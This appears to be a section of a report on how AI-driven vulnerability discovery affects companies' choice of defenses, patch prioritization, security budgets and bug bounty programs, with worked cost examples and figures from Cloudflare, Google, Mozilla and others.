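Cisco says it scanned 1.8 billion lines of code in eight weeks, a job that would have taken its researchers eight years. IT-Online reports Cisco's claim that under 3 percent of the findings were false. Such rates are hard to compare because companies differ on what counts as a real finding. For example, most of the reports curl received in November described a real problem, but few described a vulnerability.

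These rates also don't show how many real flaws the automated checks rejected. Cloudflare makes no claim about how many flaws it misses, since nobody knows how many its code contains. But a team can estimate how many real flaws its own filter rejected by having experts recheck a random sample of the rejected findings. If the filter has rejected 8,000 findings and five in a sample of 100 are real, it has probably rejected about 400 real flaws.

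### Choosing between defenses

Money spent checking findings can't be spent on defenses that don't involve finding flaws. Each of these defenses raises a different cost for the attacker, and some work even against flaws nobody has discovered yet.

| Use of the next dollar | What becomes more expensive for the attacker | Does it work against unknown flaws? |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning one's own code | Finding a flaw that still works | Yes, if the team finds the flaw first |
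| Automated checking | The same, because the team fixes flaws sooner | Only if a scan has already found them |
| Faster installation | Replacing exploits that stop working sooner | No |
| Removing systems from the internet | Reaching each target | Yes |
| Stronger login | Using stolen or guessed passwords | Sometimes |
| Network separation | Moving from the first computer to valuable ones | Yes, unless the barrier itself has the flaw |
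| Detection after entry | Staying hidden long enough to do harm | Yes, if the intruder's behavior stands out |

Companies should scan their settings as well as their code. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute used models to search its own cloud systems for mistakes its staff had made in setting them up. Software makers won't send patches for such mistakes, so the owner has to find them.

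Anthropic recommends patching faster and using protections that don't depend on any single patch arriving in time, such as safer default settings, a second login step (like a code from a phone), and detailed logs. A second login step helps most against stolen passwords. It can fail if the login software itself has a flaw, like the one criminals used AI to exploit in May.

Cloudflare makes a stronger case for these protections in *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us*, published in May. Some security teams told the company they were trying to install patches within two hours of a flaw's publication. Cloudflare argues that a team whose tests take a day can meet that target only by skipping them, and that the resulting bugs may be worse than the original flaw. It prefers blocking access to flawed code and designing programs so that a flaw in one part doesn't expose the others. Cloudflare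 sells products that do some of this, but PaperCut's customers could protect themselves before a patch existed by taking their servers off the public internet.

Better detection can also stop attacks that don't use a software flaw. Anthropic says Mythos Preview helped a bank in Project Glasswing detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. The attacker had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls, so patching the bank's software faster would probably not have helped.

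An invented example shows how AI could change a company's priorities. A serious breach would cost the company $2 million. Each year the company has a 3 percent chance of a breach through a known flaw, 1 percent through an unknown flaw and 6 percent through a stolen password. AI then makes both kinds of flaw four times as likely to cause a breach and leaves the password risk unchanged. Defending against each of the three risks costs $100,000 a year.

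| Defense | Assumed effect | Loss prevented per year before AI | Loss prevented per year with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning its own code | Halves breaches through unknown flaws | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Faster installation | Halves breaches through known flaws | $30,000 | $120,000 |
| Removing systems from the internet | Halves breaches through both kinds of flaw | $40,000 | $160,000 |
| Stronger login | Stops two thirds of breaches through passwords | $80,000 | $80,000 |
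| Separation and detection | Stop half of all intrusions before serious harm | $100,000 | $220,000 |

Before AI, only separation and detection are worth their cost, and they just break even. With AI, faster installation and removing systems from the internet are also worth their cost. But the savings overlap. If the company has already removed systems from the internet, separation and detection prevent $140,000 in losses instead of $220,000.

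The assumption about scanning is generous, because many of the unknown flaws that threaten a company are in software that someone else wrote. The calculation would be very different for a software maker, since one scan can protect all of its customers.

### Deciding which flaws to fix first

A team that can't fix everything should start with the flaws where an hour of work prevents the most expected loss. To rank them, the team can multiply each flaw's chance of being exploited by the loss that would result, then divide by the hours needed to fix it. The chance of exploitation is the hardest of the three to estimate.

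One common estimate comes from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, publishes every day. As Mosk explains, EPSS gives each published CVE entry a probability that attackers will exploit the flaw within the next 30 days. FIRST bases the scores on attacks that security firms have observed and on features of the flaw, such as its type and whether exploit code is public. EPSS can't rank new findings from a company's scan of its own code, because they have no CVE entries yet.

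EPSS, which estimates how likely a flaw is to be exploited, may have overestimated that likelihood for the flaws that companies in Project Glasswing disclosed after they got Mythos Preview. The average score stayed about the same as before, so if the scores were accurate, the number of exploited flaws should have risen along with the number disclosed. Mosk found no such rise. But the counts are too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase, and early scores partly reflect how dangerous a flaw looks rather than what attackers are doing with it.

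Microsoft's ratings may have the opposite problem. In the Windows tests by Xiao and colleagues, Mythos Preview triggered 13 of the 14 low-rated flaws but only five of the seven higher-rated ones, so the ratings didn't help predict which flaws the model could trigger. Xiao and colleagues note that Microsoft calibrates the ratings to human researchers and may need to change that.

The ratings may still have helped to predict full exploits. If the model could exploit only flaws it could also trigger, at most five of its eight exploits used the seven higher-rated flaws. At least three would then have used the other 14, and would still have worked against a team that patched only the higher-rated flaws. Microsoft is also predicting what attackers will do, which depends on more than how easy a flaw is to exploit.

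AI changes the order in which a security team should fix flaws when it raises the chance of exploitation more for some flaws than for others. If it made every flaw ten times as likely to be exploited, the team would have to work faster, but in the same order. Suppose a simple flaw has a 10 percent chance of causing a $100,000 loss, and a difficult one has a 0.5 percent chance of causing a $1 million loss. The expected losses are $10,000 and $5,000, so if both take equally long to fix, the simple flaw should come first. If AI raises the chance for the difficult flaw to 5 percent, its expected loss becomes $50,000 and it should come first. The PHP bugs that maintainers left unfixed because nobody could exploit them were difficult flaws like this one.

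Tenable suggests ranking flaws by testing whether a model can build a working exploit, instead of guessing. A working exploit is good evidence that a flaw is dangerous, but a better model might succeed where this one fails, so a failed attempt is only weak evidence of safety. Testing can also be expensive. The Windows exploit tests cost about $750 for each of the 21 flaws, more than twice the price of three hours of an expert's time. And as Okta found, someone still has to check whether an attacker could reach the code on a real system.

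### Budgets, staff and insurance

*Vulnerability-Finding AI Races Toward Commodity Status* (2026) reports that advisers at IANS, a security research and advisory firm, tell companies to improve their patching before they pursue the newest model. They also recommend harnesses that work with any model. If several companies sell models that are equally good at finding flaws, prices should fall, and a team that has built everything around one model may struggle to switch.

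Cloudflare already budgets this way. It can swap one model for another, and it limits how many tasks its agents may run on each code repository so it can spend more where they keep finding bugs. Searching for bugs accounts for almost all the computing cost. A single run finds only about half the bugs that several would, and each additional run on the same code costs about half as much as the first. Cloudflare uses its full system for periodic sweeps and recommends smaller, cheaper systems for checking each code change.

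Paying the staff who make the fixes is a separate cost. At Mozilla, security fixes now take up more than a quarter of the Firefox team's engineering effort. Engineers who move to this work have less time for new features, so the cost may not show up in the security budget.

Companies that mostly use other firms' software may need to spend differently. Broadcom, a large software supplier, expects these companies' first defense to be applying updates and other protections quickly. It thinks most of them will rely on suppliers rather than build their own systems for running AI models.

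Insurers could push smaller companies to spend more on basic protections. It is much easier for an insurer to ask whether a customer requires a second login step or keeps backups than to judge whether the customer's software has undiscovered flaws. But policies usually run for a year, so new terms reach most customers only when they renew.

### What companies pay for outside reports

Bug bounties work best when finding a flaw is expensive and checking a report is cheap. Suppose a company receives 100 reports, spends $300 checking each one and pays $1,000 for each valid one. If only five are valid, it spends $30,000 on checking and $5,000 on rewards, or $7,000 per valid report. If 50 are valid, it spends $1,600 per valid report. When most reports are invalid, lowering the rewards saves little unless it also reduces the number of reports.

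AI-generated bug reports strained several bounty programs in 2026. *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, published by Computing, says submissions to Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programs for other companies, more than quadrupled during three weeks in March. Most were false or low-quality. The software company Nextcloud paused its program in April for a similar reason. In July, GitHub split its program into public and private schemes after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). By the end of September, Intel had stopped paying for reports, though a critical flaw could recently have earned $100,000 (Antipov, 2026, *ИИ уничтожил Bug Bounty. Даже Intel перестала платить за найденные уязвимости*).

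The Internet Bug Bounty, which software companies fund jointly, stopped taking new reports because people were finding flaws faster than they could be fixed. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that 80 percent of the program's payouts had gone to people who found flaws and 20 percent to work on fixing them. HackerOne said this balance had to change.

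Google shifted its bug bounties toward flaws that AI has trouble finding. It now pays up to $1.5 million for an attack that takes over the security chip in a Pixel phone without the owner clicking on anything and that persists on the phone, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M*. If the attack doesn't persist, the limit is $750,000. Google also reduced its standard rewards for Chrome. In its announcement, quoted in Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, Google said AI had made it much easier to explain a flaw, propose a fix and find variants of known problems.

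Google apparently didn't change its bounties to save money. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) reports that the company paid a record $17.1 million in bounties in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026. In October, Google partly reversed the Chrome cuts and quadrupled the base rewards for memory errors, according to Kovacs's *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* (2026). But Garland's *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (2026) reported the same month that the company had also frozen its bounty program for open-source software. In November, OpenAI raised its top reward for exceptional critical findings to $172,000, according to Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

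Companies with the best models still got many reports of flaws from outsiders. Mosk found that the average company in Project Glasswing went from publishing about four flaws a month that it had found itself to publishing 32, while reports from outside researchers roughly tripled. Many of the outside reports came from people who had not been credited with finding a flaw in 2024.

Established researchers moved away from the Glasswing companies' code. Those who had worked only on that code in 2024 reported 57 percent fewer flaws in it after the launch, compared with researchers who hadn't worked on it. The same group reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other companies outside China. Part of the decline may have begun before the launch. If the shift continues, companies without the best models will receive more reports from experienced researchers, which should make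 their software safer but will also give their security teams more to check.
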